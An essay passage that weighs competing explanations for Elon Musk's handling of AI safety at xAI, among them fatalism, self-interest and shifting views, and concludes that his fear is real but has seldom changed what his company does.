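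Fatalism is a poor explanation for how he ran xAI. Someone who thinks he cannot stop the race can still publish a safety report on time, join a forum that shares warnings, and test an image generator before millions of people use it, all of which cost little compared with a data centre. If he believed that everything depended on who built superintelligence first, he should have cared more than his rivals did about the character of his own model.

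Self-interest explains the lawsuits, the late frameworks, his sudden respect for Anthropic and a pause letter that would have held back only his competitors. It does not easily explain his $10 million gift for safety research, or why he supported SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on xAI, when he could have kept quiet. It also does not explain why he accepted the European safety chapter when Meta had shown that a large company could refuse the whole code.

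Another possible explanation is that his views simply change with his circumstances. He admired Anthropic when it became a customer, stressed deregulation when speaking to ministers, and backed a slowdown on a day when much of the industry was doing so. This explanation fits his reversals in 2026 better than the others do. But it is compatible with almost anything he might do next, so it predicts very little. It also doesn't explain why he has consistently called AI an existential danger since 2014, or why he has spent most of his time since 2015 either building it or trying to.

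Most plausibly, Musk's fear is real but has seldom changed what his company does when the change would slow it down or cost it money. His support for SB 1047 is the main exception, and the bill never became law. Amodei's plan is now an easier test of his sincerity. Anthropic invited outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Musk, who said Amodei was right, could do the same at SpaceXSI without anyone's permission.
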